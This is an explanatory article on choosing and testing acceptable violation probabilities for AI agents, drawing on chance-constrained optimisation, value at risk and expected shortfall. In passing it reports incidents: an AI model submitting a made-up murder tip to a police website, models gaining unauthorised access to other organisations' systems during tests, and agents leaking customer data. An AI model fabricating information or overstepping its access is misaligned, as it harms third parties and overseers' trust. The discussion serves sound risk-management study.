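# Choosing and validating acceptable violation probabilities for deployed AI agents

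## What is an acceptable violation probability?

An acceptable violation probability is the highest probability of a forbidden event that the people responsible for an AI agent will tolerate in one run. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as sending email, making payments or filling in web forms. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program whose output is partly random, so the same instruction can lead to different actions on different runs. Anyone who releases such an agent accepts some chance that it will do something forbidden, even if no one has put a number on that chance.

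Other fields have long set numerical limits on the probability of failure. Planners have used chance constraints, which require a condition to hold with at least a stated probability, since the 1950s. Bank supervisors have compared limits on rare trading losses with actual results since the 1990s. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. It finds that AI developers mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of model skill that trigger extra precautions. These thresholds are used as a proxy for risk but do not give the probability of any harm. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of research on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour, recommends that developers state safety for randomly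 behaving agents as a violation probability below some ε, but only one of the studies it includes does so.

### Terms

An *episode* is one run of an agent on one task, from instruction to finish. Researchers call the record of an episode a trace or trajectory. In the *SAFETYDRIFT* experiments (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), a trace is the sequence of actions an agent took and the results it got back, usually 2 to 25 steps. The episode is a better unit than the single action because harm often comes from a combination of actions. The paper's example is an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent reads customer emails, saves what it needs to a file and emails the team. Each action fits the instruction, but the email to the team contains raw customer data.

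A *violation* is an event, defined in advance, that the agent must not cause. The *violation probability*, p, is the true and unknown probability that an episode contains a violation. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) offers a way to make this exact. Since the model draws its output at random, every possible trajectory has some probability given the task. Adding up the probabilities of all trajectories that contain a violation gives the violation probability for that task, and averaging over the tasks that users actually bring gives

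p = Σ P(task) × P(violation | task).

The framework treats the responses of websites and other software as fixed once the agent has acted. In real use these responses also vary, and p should include that variation.

The probability p therefore describes an agent in use, not a model on its own, and it changes when the same model is given different tools or users. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran one model on four kinds of task and recorded violations in 4% of system administration traces and in all 100 traces for research and communication. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary office work because the researchers designed the scenarios to include opportunities for violations. Some of the difference between tasks may also come from their labelling method, which could not detect whether an agent had cleaned up an email before sending it.

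The *violation limit*, ε, is the highest violation probability that someone has declared acceptable. *Exposure*, N, is the number of episodes in a stated period, across all copies of the agent and all customers. On average, an agent whose violation probability equals ε produces N × ε episodes with a violation in that period.

### The Philadelphia tip

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website for tips about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The model had made this up, according to *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026). Anyone trying to record this event as a violation would have had to answer several questions that nobody had settled beforehand.

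The violation rate depends on what counts as an episode. Anthropic described the model as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", so an episode could be a single generated task, a single webpage or the entire job. If the job had covered 10,000 pages (a hypothetical figure), the same tip would be one violation in 10,000 episodes if each page is an episode, or one in one if the whole job is.

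It is also unclear which rule the model broke. Anthropic's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but, as Hutchinson reports, they did not forbid submitting forms as such. A false murder tip is arguably destructive, but a strict reader of the list could record no violation. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts such behaviour into four categories, and the tip plainly fits the one for submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. That rule is sensible, but it came after the event. A limit on violations means little if the definition of a violation can be changed after an incident to include or exclude it.

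Anthropic and the police differed on severity. Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases it had found as minimal. The Associated Press reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never been forwarded. Their statement nevertheless spoke of real victims and grieving families. Both positions are reasonable, since Anthropic was grading the outcome and the police were reacting to the act. But the outcome stayed small because of the spam mark, which police officials did not explain and the agent had no part in. A limit meant to describe the agent is therefore better based on what the agent did than on the outcome.

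Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. A count of known violations would have omitted the tip for those 72 days. Any check that relies on operating records has the same problem.

A measured violation rate also depends on exposure, meaning which transcripts are counted as chances for a violation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. It later found a fourth in a set that the scan had missed, widened the search to about 481 million transcripts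 of many kinds, and found no others as severe. Four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. An agent held to a limit of 1 in 100,000 would appear to exceed it at the first rate, but to be more than a thousand times below it at the second. The larger collection also included logs of subagents, helpers that an agent starts for part of a task, so one episode may have produced several transcripts.

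### An office agent with two limits

In a hypothetical example, a company sells an office agent that has access to its customers' email and payment accounts and completes 2 million episodes a year. A violation is an irreversible action that the user did not authorise, such as sending a contract to the wrong client or paying an invoice nobody approved. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) similarly counts unauthorised irreversible tool calls that executed successfully. An email left in the drafts folder or a payment rejected by the bank is therefore not a violation.

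The company sets ε at 1 in 100,000 per episode. With 2 million episodes this allows

2,000,000 × 0.00001 = 20 violations a year.

An agent exactly at the limit will average 20 violations a year. If episodes go wrong independently of one another, its yearly count will fall between 12 and 29 in about 19 years out of 20. A count of 15 or 25 in one year therefore doesn't prove whether an agent is within its limit. Whether 20 misdirected emails and payments a year are acceptable in exchange for 2 million finished tasks is a separate question, and there are several methods for deciding it.

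One figure cannot serve for every kind of mistake, though. The company also wants at most a 1% chance per year of a single catastrophic payment error, say a wrong payment of more than $1 million. If each episode carries a probability q of such an error, and episodes are again independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − (1 − q)^N, which is very close to N × q when that product is small. Setting N × q to 0.01 gives

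q = 0.01 / 2,000,000 = 0.000000005,

or 5 in a billion. This severe limit is 2,000 times stricter than the ordinary one. At a steady 2 million episodes a year, an agent exactly at it would make one catastrophic payment per century on average. If the business doubled, the company would have to halve the limit to keep the yearly chance at 1%.

### The limit and the test error

People easily confuse the limit ε with another small number, the *test error* α. The test error is the probability that a test passes an agent whose violation probability is above ε, so it describes the reliability of the evidence rather than the agent's behavior.

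Suppose the company runs 100,000 trial episodes that resemble real use, and releases the office agent only if none of them contains a violation. An agent whose violation probability is just above 1 in 100,000 will pass with probability (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 37%. So α is 37%, and the test is weak. If the company requires 300,000 clean trials instead, α falls to about 5%, while the limit stays at 1 in 100,000.

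The same evidence can also support different pairs of numbers. If the company kept its 100,000 trials and relaxed the limit to 3 in 100,000, α would again be about 5%. A claim such as "we are 95% sure the agent is safe" is therefore incomplete unless it states the limit that defines "safe". An α of 5% also does not mean that 5% of episodes will go wrong, or that 5% of released agents exceed their limit. The share of released agents that exceed their limit depends on how many such agents the company tested, which α does not measure.

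### Why the limit is not zero

No amount of testing can show that an agent's violation probability is zero, though zero seems the natural limit because a violation is by definition something the agent must not cause. An agent with a violation probability of 1 in a billion per episode has a 99.9% chance of completing a million trial episodes without a violation. For any longer trial, there is a smaller nonzero probability that would be just as likely to go undetected.

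A useful agent could hardly meet such a limit anyway. If its output is random and its tools permit a harmful action, that action will normally have some probability, however small. Dhodapkar and Pishori model an agent's episode as an absorbing Markov chain, in which a system moves at random between states and can enter one state that it never leaves. Their states are levels of risk, and the permanent one is "violated", because "you cannot unleak data or unsend an email". They calculate that every agent will reach it with probability 1 if it runs unsupervised forever. The mathematics is right, but the result depends on the model having no state for finishing the task. Real episodes end, and 171 of the 357 traces in their own data ended without a violation. A limit can sensibly cap the probability of a violation within an episode of finite length.

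A company can lower the probability of a violation by stopping the agent more often, but this makes the agent less useful, and reaching zero this way would leave an agent that does nothing. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes this trade-off for a monitor that estimates, for instance, how likely a document is to contain personal information, and blocks actions when the probability is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful actions but also more safe ones. Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor that caught 36 of 38 violating traces in their test and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe ones.

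For some actions, it is better to remove the agent's ability to take them. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports one such step. Software outside the agent enforces a block whatever the agent produces, unlike an instruction such as the one Claude Haiku 4.5 had received. In the office example, the payment system could refuse every transfer above $1 million unless a person approves it. That is a far more believable way to meet a limit of 5 in a billion than any number of trials, and it causes little disruption if customers seldom need such transfers. Blocking email in general would make no sense, since sending email is most of the agent's job.

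Even a block leaves some probability of a violation, because people can set it up wrongly. The four break-ins that Anthropic investigated happened in tests that were supposed to have no internet access but had it because of a misconfiguration.

### Value at risk

Whereas a violation limit caps the probability of a given event, the *value at risk* (VaR) that banks use is the loss that will be exceeded only with a given probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $10 million, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two to three days a year. Banks use VaR to limit the risk their trading desks may take and to report that risk to managers and investors. From the 1990s they could also use it, with their supervisors' permission, to calculate how much capital they had to hold against trading losses, under rules from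 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The committee is a group of central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions that agrees minimum standards, which its members then put into force at home. The office agent's severe limit can also be stated as a VaR. If the chance of a wrong payment above $1 million is at most 1% a year then, leaving smaller errors aside, the agent's one-year VaR at the 99% level is at most $1 million.

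## How does chance-constrained optimisation limit the probability of a violation?

Chance-constrained optimisation finds the best plan or design whose probability of breaking a rule stays within a chosen limit. It began in the 1950s, when Charnes, Cooper and Symonds were helping Standard Oil of New Jersey schedule the production and storage of heating oil, for which demand depended on the weather. Company policy was to meet all demand, but a cold enough winter could make that impossible. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that this had already happened several times. The researchers first modelled the weather as an opponent that always picked the worst winter for the company. Such "clairvoyant malevolence" seemed a poor description of weather, so they looked for a rule that would hold "almost all, but not all, the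 time". Their model appeared in 1958 in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, and Charnes and Cooper set out the general method a year later in *Chance-Constrained Programming*.

In its usual form the problem is to

maximise f(x) subject to P(g(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here x is the planner's choice, such as how much oil to store, and f(x) measures how good that choice is, for example by how much money it saves. The symbol ξ (xi) stands for the random quantities, such as the winter's demand. The function g measures how badly the rule is broken. For oil, g is demand minus stock, which is zero or less when there is enough. The chance constraint therefore requires the stock to last with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

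For the office agent, x could be a few settings, such as the payment size above which the agent must ask for approval. Then f(x) is the number of tasks the agent finishes without help, and g is positive when an episode contains a violation. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, point out that a single chance constraint is equivalent to requiring the value at risk of g, at level 1 − ε, to be at most zero.

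When an agent must follow several rules, a limit can cover each rule separately (individual constraints) or all of them together (a joint constraint). Suppose the office company set separate limits of 1 in 100,000 for unauthorised emails and for unauthorised payments. Up to 2 in 100,000 episodes could then break at least one of the rules, which is 40 a year instead of 20. The company's definition of a violation includes both, so its limit is a joint constraint. Individual constraints are easier to calculate with, and a planner can replace a joint constraint with individual ones whose limits add up to the joint limit. This ensures that the joint limit is met, but it is stricter than necessary if the agent tends to break the rules in the same episodes.

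### The safety margin depends on the assumed distribution

If the uncertain quantity follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), a chance constraint becomes a simple safety margin. For example, an oil company might expect winter demand of 100,000 barrels, with a standard deviation of 10,000, and accept a 1% chance of running out. In a normal distribution, 99% of outcomes lie below the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations, so the company needs 123,300 barrels. Geng and Xie suggest that problems with normally distributed uncertainty may be the only chance-constrained problems that are easy to solve.

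A planner who knows the mean and variance of demand, but not the shape of its distribution, needs a much larger margin. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the probability that any random quantity exceeds its mean by t or more is at most σ²/(σ² + t²), where σ is the standard deviation. *Robust Chance Constrained Complex Zero-Sum Games* (2026) derives the margin by requiring this bound to be no greater than ε and solving for t:

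t ≥ σ × √((1 − ε)/ε).

At ε = 1% the margin is 9.95 standard deviations, so the company needs 199,500 barrels. No smaller margin covers every distribution with that mean and variance, a result that *Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) traces to Marshall and Olkin. In the worst case, demand is about 99,000 barrels in 99 winters out of 100 and about 199,500 in the other. That pattern may be odd for weather, but it is natural for an agent that makes no payment errors in nearly every episode and a very large one in the rest.

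The table gives both margins for several limits. Its last column shows how high the true violation probability could be if a planner used the normal margin but the distribution was not normal.

| Limit ε | Margin if normal (standard deviations) | Margin if only mean and variance are known | Highest possible violation probability with the normal margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.00 | 38% |
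| 1% | 2.33 | 9.95 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 31.6 | 9.5% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 4.26 | 316 | 5.2% |

*Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Flexibility Planning for Integrated Energy System* (2021) says the two margins differ by a factor of 2 to 5. That is right for limits of about 1% or looser, but at 1 in 100,000 the factor is 74. At that limit, if a planner wrongly assumed a normal distribution, the true probability of a violation could be more than 5,000 times the limit. A margin of 316 standard deviations would be impractical for almost anyone. A mean and a variance are therefore not enough to support a limit as strict as the office agent's, and the company needs evidence about the rare cases themselves.

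Even the larger margin relies on a known mean and variance. *Data-Driven Moment-Based Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2021) notes that in many applications people have to estimate both from samples, which adds another source of error.

### Why these problems are hard

Even checking whether a design meets a chance constraint is hard. An exact calculation means integrating over many random quantities at once, which is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. The usual alternative is simulation, but rare events need very large simulations. To estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000 with a relative standard error of 10%, a company must simulate about 10 million episodes, enough to see about 100 violations. It would have to repeat this for every design it considered.

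Optimisation is easiest when the acceptable designs form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Chance constraints often break this property, which is another reason the best design is hard to find. For example, the oil company might have a northern and a southern depot and only enough spare oil to protect one of them against a cold snap. Each region has a 0.8% chance of a cold snap, never in the same winter, and the limit on the probability of a shortage is 1%. If all the spare oil goes north, the company runs out only when the south freezes, so the probability is 0.8%. It is the same if all the oil goes south. An even split is a mixture of these two acceptable designs, but it leaves both depots without enough oil for a cold snap, so the probability of a shortage is 1.6%, which exceeds the limit.

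Geng and Xie report that the general problem is strongly NP-hard and that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee an answer within a fixed factor of the best one. Planners therefore use approximations, such as limiting expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst cases), which keeps the problem convex when g is convex.

### The scenario approach

Calafiore and Campi introduced another approximation in the mid-2000s. In their scenario approach, the designer draws N random cases, or scenarios, and picks the best design that obeys the rule in all of them. The designer doesn't have to know the distribution or calculate any tail probability. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a sufficient number of cases:

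N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

In this formula, ε is the violation limit, ln is the natural logarithm, and d is the number of quantities the optimiser can choose. The symbol β is the probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the resulting design exceeds the limit. It plays much the same role as the test error α.

Campi and colleagues used the formula to design a controller that cancels noise in a system with four uncertain parameters. They had to choose three quantities: two controller settings and an upper bound on the remaining noise. With ε at 1% and β at 1 in 10 billion, the formula gives 200 × (23.03 + 3), or 5,206 cases. The resulting controller keeps the noise within its bound for all but at most 1% of the possible systems. It performed worse than a conventional design optimal for the system the designers thought most likely when tested on that system, but better when the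 parameters were different. An earlier formula by Calafiore and Campi, quoted in *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-tailed Chance Constrained Optimization* (2020), would have required about 7,800 cases.

N grows slowly as β shrinks, because β appears only inside a logarithm. Reducing β from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ less than doubles N. Tightening the limit ε increases N much faster, since halving ε doubles N. If the office company tuned three settings in this way, with ε at 1 in 100,000 and β at 1 in 10 billion, it would need 5.2 million recorded episodes, or more than two and a half years of operation.

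The formula simplifies a more exact condition, which shows how many extra episodes tuning requires. With one setting to choose, the exact condition is (1 − ε)^N ≤ β. This is the same calculation as for the office agent's release test, which needs about 300,000 clean episodes for an error of 5%. With three settings to choose, the number rises to about 630,000 because the company uses the same data to choose the settings and to certify them.

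Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026) stress in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* that the guarantee holds for any distribution, provided the samples are independent. They tested the approach on a model of a Boeing 747 and on a simulated two-tank system. Their controller drew its scenarios from a store of its own past prediction errors and violated its constraints much less often than the standard version. Such a store is useful only while future errors resemble past ones, so they also built a version that keeps collecting new errors. The independence condition is hard to meet for office agents. For example, if someone sends the same malicious email to thousands of customers, the resulting episodes are not independent samples.

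The original theory also required convexity, which few AI systems have. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, use a broader version without that requirement. Once the design is made, the designer counts how many of the scenarios determined it, and a smaller count gives a lower certified probability of failure. Their new result lets the designer also certify a property that was not used in the design, without collecting more data.

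The design procedure must still leave the design unchanged when a case is added that the current design handles correctly, and change it when the added case is handled wrongly. A company could choose an approval threshold this way. Ordinary training of a language model doesn't qualify, because it adjusts the model even on examples that the model already handles well. These guarantees are therefore better suited to a few settings around a model than to the model itself.

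### Average limits and per-episode limits

Researchers who train agents by trial and error usually limit the average number of violations, not the probability of one. They describe the task as a constrained Markov decision process, a model in which an agent acts step by step under uncertainty, and solve

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ b.

E means the average over episodes, R is the reward earned in an episode, C is the number of violations in it, and b is the budget. An agent can meet a budget of one violation per episode by committing exactly one in every episode, or by committing none in nine episodes and ten in the tenth.

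The difference is smaller at very low limits. The share of episodes with a violation cannot exceed the average number of violations per episode, because each of those episodes contains at least one. If the office agent averages at most 1 violation per 100,000 episodes, it therefore also meets its limit of 1 in 100,000 on the share of episodes with a violation. But neither kind of limit prevents many violations from occurring in the same episode. Twenty wrong payments in a year could come from 20 customers' episodes or from just one.

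In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (August 2026), Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley compared the two kinds of limit in Craftax, a survival game. They set three rules that an agent could gain points by breaking: no killing harmless animals, no harvesting more than eight units of wood, and no killing hostile creatures from a distance. They trained agents by four methods in 183 runs and counted every violation in about 2,400 episodes for each configuration. The rule about hostile creatures was uninformative because even unconstrained agents almost never broke it.

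The average-limit agent received a penalty for each violation, and the training program raised the penalty whenever recent episodes averaged more violations than the limit allowed. The per-episode agent received a reward for playing well only while the current episode contained no more than one violation. The researchers compared versions of these two agents that had nearly equal game scores.

| Rule | Agent | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
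|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless animals | Per-episode | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Harmless animals | Average-limit | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Wood | Per-episode | 10% | 1.14 |
| Wood | Average-limit | 55% | 3.73 |

Under the animal rule, the difference is small but clear, and the better-behaved agent scored almost as well. The difference under the wood rule looks larger but is less reliable. If a tenth of the per-episode agent's episodes contained two or more violations, its worst tenth should average at least 2, not 1.14. Both figures can be right only if they are averages over training runs with very different results, and one of the runs did collapse. The study used a single game and three runs per configuration, so it is better evidence that average limits can hide bad episodes than of how often they do. Singh and colleagues accept that an average limit is enough where only the long-run total matters, as with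 a power budget.

### A chance constraint around any AI model

Singh and colleagues built the limit into training. *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead applies a chance constraint to the outputs of an existing model of any kind. The model proposes actions, and a separate classifier predicts whether each one is safe. The framework uses the classifier's record on cases with known answers to estimate the probability that the prediction is wrong. An optimiser then picks the best action whose estimated risk is below the threshold. If there is none, it falls back on a default action that the designers know to be safe. For the office agent, that default could be saving a draft and asking the user.

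In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. It had 3 collisions in 10 million actions, while agents trained with a standard average-limit method had 1,000 to 3,000 at the same level of performance. But the simulation ran in rounds of 1,000 actions, so the robot had about 3 collisions per 10,000 rounds. If a round counts as an episode, that is 30 times the office agent's limit.

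The framework also worked with a small language model, which wrote 16 possible answers to each prompt and gave a fixed refusal if the classifier rejected them all. Another model supplied the safety labels, so the results show how often that model labelled answers as harmful.

The robot experiment used 5 million safe and 5 million unsafe labelled examples. A simulator can easily produce that many, but a company would struggle to find 5 million examples of unauthorised payments. Kim and colleagues prove that the number of labelled examples needed is at most A × a^(−2n), where a is the highest acceptable rate of classification errors, n is the number of dimensions of the input, and A is a constant. Halving the error rate multiplies this bound by 4 if n is 1, and by about a million if n is 10. The number actually needed may be much lower, but the bound offers little reassurance for agents that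 read long documents, because their inputs have many dimensions.

The user must also specify what share of proposed actions are unsafe. Suppose the classifier wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 unsafe actions and approves almost all safe ones. If 1% of proposed actions are unsafe, about 1 in 100,000 approved actions will be unsafe. If the true share is 10%, the figure is about 1 in 9,000. An attacker could cause such an increase by sending the agent many malicious requests. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attacks unlike anything in the data could undermine the guarantee, and propose continually updating the data and the assumed share.

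### Optimising up to the limit

The main weakness of chance-constrained optimisation is that, if taking more risk brings any benefit, the best design within the limit is usually right at the limit. In Craftax, the per-episode agent that could kill one animal without losing its credit did so in 56% of episodes and scored 34.2. Under a strict rule against killing, the same kind of agent killed almost none and scored 30.9. A company that optimises its office agent under a limit of 1 in 100,000 should therefore expect about 20 violations a year, rather than treat 20 as an unlikely worst case.

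That assumes the company can estimate the violation probability correctly. Some estimates will be too low, and an optimiser will tend to select those designs, even if nobody is trying to get around the limit. Suppose the company tries 200 versions of its agent, all with a true violation probability of 3 in 100,000, and runs 100,000 trials of each. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no violations, so about 10 of the 200 will show none. The company releases the most useful of these and gets 60 violations a year.

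The methods described here make some allowance for this. The scenario formula requires more cases for each extra setting. Kim and colleagues deliberately overestimate risk because they train and test on the same data. Geng and Xie describe methods that replace the true probability with the share of failures in a sample, and these methods need a stricter limit on that share than the limit they are meant to guarantee. These corrections account for bad luck in sampling, but they don't help if customers start giving the agent a new kind of task. A simple check for the selection problem is to test the chosen version again on episodes that weren't used to choose it. In another 100,000 trials, the version that looked perfect would have a 95% chance of showing at least one violation.

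## Should a limit count violations or weigh their size?

A violation limit counts every violation equally, whatever it costs. The 20 violations a year that the office agent's limit allows would cost $20,000 in total at $1,000 each, and $20 million at $1 million each. The company's severe limit covers payment errors above $1 million, but an error of $900,000 still counts the same as one of $50. Value at risk, a loss that outcomes rarely exceed, has a similar gap because it does not measure how large the loss is when they do exceed it.

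### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases. Researchers in optimisation call it conditional value at risk (CVaR). If s is the fraction, and VaR(u) is the smallest loss that outcomes exceed with probability at most u, then

ES = (1/s) × ∫₀ˢ VaR(u) du.

The integral averages the value at risk over every tail fraction from 0 (the most extreme outcomes) to s. For a 99% ES, s = 1%.

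Suppose the office company has 1,000 customers, and its 20 violations in a year each affect a different customer. The table compares two hypothetical versions of the agent, both exactly at the violation limit.

| Customer's loss in the year | Customers, version A | Customers, version B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 980 | 980 |
| $1,000 | 15 | 15 |
| $10,000 | 5 | 0 |
| $900,000 | 0 | 5 |
| **99% VaR** | **$1,000** | **$1,000** |
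| **99% ES** | **$5,500** | **$450,500** |

The 99% value at risk is $1,000 for both versions because only 5 customers in 1,000 lose more than that. The expected shortfall averages the losses of the 10 worst-hit customers, so it is 82 times higher for version B.

Those 10 customers include only five of the 15 who lost $1,000. Averaging all losses at or above the VaR, which is how ES is often described, would include all 20 affected customers and give version A an ES of only $3,250. The two definitions agree when the loss distribution is continuous. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to distributions in which single loss amounts have positive probability, as they do in any table of recorded cases.

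### The coherence argument

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". A position that does at least as well as another in every outcome must not have a higher risk. Adding $1 million in cash must lower the risk by $1 million. Doubling a position must double its risk. The risk of two positions held together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks, a property called subadditivity. ES has all four properties, but VaR can violate subadditivity.

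For example, a company might run two independent activities, each with a 0.8% chance of losing $1 million in a year and no other possible loss. Each has a 99% value at risk (VaR) of zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1%. The chance that at least one of them makes a loss is 1 − 0.992², or 1.59%, so their combined 99% VaR is $1 million. A manager who checked only the VaR of each activity would see no risk. The 99% expected shortfall (ES) of each activity is $800,000, since the loss occurs in four fifths of the worst 1% of cases. Their combined ES is about $1,006,000, which is less than the $1.6 million total of their separate ES values.

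This argument against VaR doesn't apply to a violation limit. The probability that at least one of two activities goes wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, which here is 1.6%. VaR lacks this property because it converts a probability into an amount of money, which can jump from zero to $1 million when the probability crosses 1%.

How often VaR fails in practice is disputed. Danielsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity re–examined*, found that it is subadditive in most practical applications, and saw no reason to adopt a more complicated measure just for coherence. But *Bigger Is Not Always Safer* (Rau-Bredow, 2019) reports that the Basel Committee has suggested the flaw matters more for credit risk and operational risk (losses from failed processes, people and systems) than for market risk. An agent's mistaken payments are operational losses that are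 usually zero and occasionally large, as in the example of the two activities, so the finding by Danielsson and colleagues offers little reassurance about them.

Rau-Bredow rejects subadditivity as a general principle. Suppose one bank holds risky assets and another has borrowed heavily from other banks. A large loss at the first bank brings down only that bank if the two stay separate, but if they merge, the same loss can bring down both, along with the banks that lent to the second. Merging two agents can similarly create new risk. An agent that reads email and an agent that makes payments may each be fairly safe, but a single agent that does both can receive a fraudulent invoice and pay it. The company would have to measure the merged agent's losses afresh, because the separate agents' ES figures don't limit how large those losses can be.

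### How to calculate and optimise expected shortfall

VaR is hard to minimise when people estimate it from samples, because a search can get stuck at a plan that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. ES looks harder still, since its definition depends on VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to calculate both at once. For a loss L and any amount r, let

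F(r) = r + (1/s) × E[max(L − r, 0)].

One can think of r as a reserve. The formula adds the cost of the reserve to a charge of 1/s dollars per dollar of expected loss above r. Raising the reserve by $1 costs $1 and saves 1/s dollars times the probability that the loss exceeds r. The saving equals the cost when that probability is s, so r is then the VaR, and F equals the ES.

For version A with s at 1%, F is $6,500 at a reserve of zero, $5,500 at a reserve of $1,000, and $10,000 at a reserve of $10,000. The lowest value, $5,500, is the ES in the table, and the reserve that produces it, $1,000, is the VaR.

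If the loss also depends on a plan x, an optimiser can choose x and r together. The problem is convex if the loss is convex in x and the permitted plans form a convex set. With sampled cases and linear losses, it becomes a linear program, which can be solved quickly even with thousands of variables. Rockafellar and Uryasev tested the method on a portfolio of large-company shares, small-company shares and US government bonds. They assumed normally distributed returns, for which the portfolio with the lowest ES also has the lowest variance, so they could check their result against a known answer.

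Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, used CVaR to replace a chance constraint with a condition that is easier to handle. Suppose g is positive when the rule is broken. The violation probability is then the average of a step function that is 1 when g is positive and 0 otherwise. The sudden step makes the problem hard, so Nemirovski and Shapiro replaced it with a ramp, max(1 + g/t, 0), where t is a positive number. The ramp is never below the step, so if the ramp's average is at most ε, so is the violation probability. Choosing the best t turns this condition into the requirement that the CVaR of g, at level 1 − ε, be at most zero. They showed that no other convex curve used in this way gives a tighter bound.

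The substitute is safe because CVaR is never less than VaR, but it is also stricter. Suppose the company wants losses above $1,000 in no more than 1 in 100,000 episodes. A chance constraint allows 20 such losses a year, of any size. The CVaR version requires the average loss in the worst 1 in 100,000 episodes to be at most $1,000. If every violation costs $10,000, violations can make up only a tenth of those worst episodes, which allows 2 a year. If every violation costs $900,000, the limit allows about one every 45 years. This extra strictness is unnecessary for someone who cares only about the number of violations, but it may be what the office company needs.

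### Why Basel replaced value at risk

The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) confirmed a plan to replace 99% VaR with 97.5% ES in setting banks' capital for trading losses. The committee had concluded that VaR failed to capture "tail risk", the size of rare losses, and had given banks an incentive to take on more of it. It lowered the level to 97.5% because it expected a "broadly similar level of risk capture" with generally more stable results.

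A bank with normally distributed losses would need practically the same capital under either rule. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formulas, 99% VaR for such losses is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and 97.5% ES is 2.34.

The 97.5% ES and the 99% VaR diverge when the distribution has a fat tail, where very large losses are more common than under a normal distribution. In a simple model called a power law, each doubling of the loss divides the probability of exceeding it by a fixed number. The ES is 26% higher than the VaR if that number is 4, and nearly five times as high if it is 2.14. If the number is 2, the ES is infinite, because the rare losses grow as fast as their probabilities shrink. Both versions of the office agent have a 99% VaR of $1,000, but the 97.5% ES is $2,600 for version A and $180,600 for version B.

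Banks needed to change their calibration data as well as their risk measure. Before the financial crisis, they calibrated their models to current market conditions, which were calm, and the Basel Committee found that this had left them with too little capital. It therefore proposed that they calibrate expected shortfall (ES) to the worst 12-month period for their portfolio in data going back at least to 2005. The equivalent for an office agent would be to measure its losses during a wave of fraudulent emails instead of in an ordinary month.

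Banks doubted that the new measure would be stable. The Risk.net article *VAR replacement may be too volatile, banks warn* reports that Gary Dunn of Morgan Stanley warned at an industry conference that it might be too volatile. The first impact study had shown an 80% jump in ES for one mixed portfolio. One portfolio is weak evidence about the average bank, but large swings are a natural result of including the largest losses.

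The Basel standard now requires banks that use internal models to calculate 97.5% ES daily, according to the Bank for International Settlements. National adoption has been slow. Bautzer and Wilkes pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (May 2026) that the American proposal had no deadline. A month later, the European Commission postponed the new market risk framework by three years to see how the United States and Britain would apply it, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026).

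### Is expected shortfall harder to validate?

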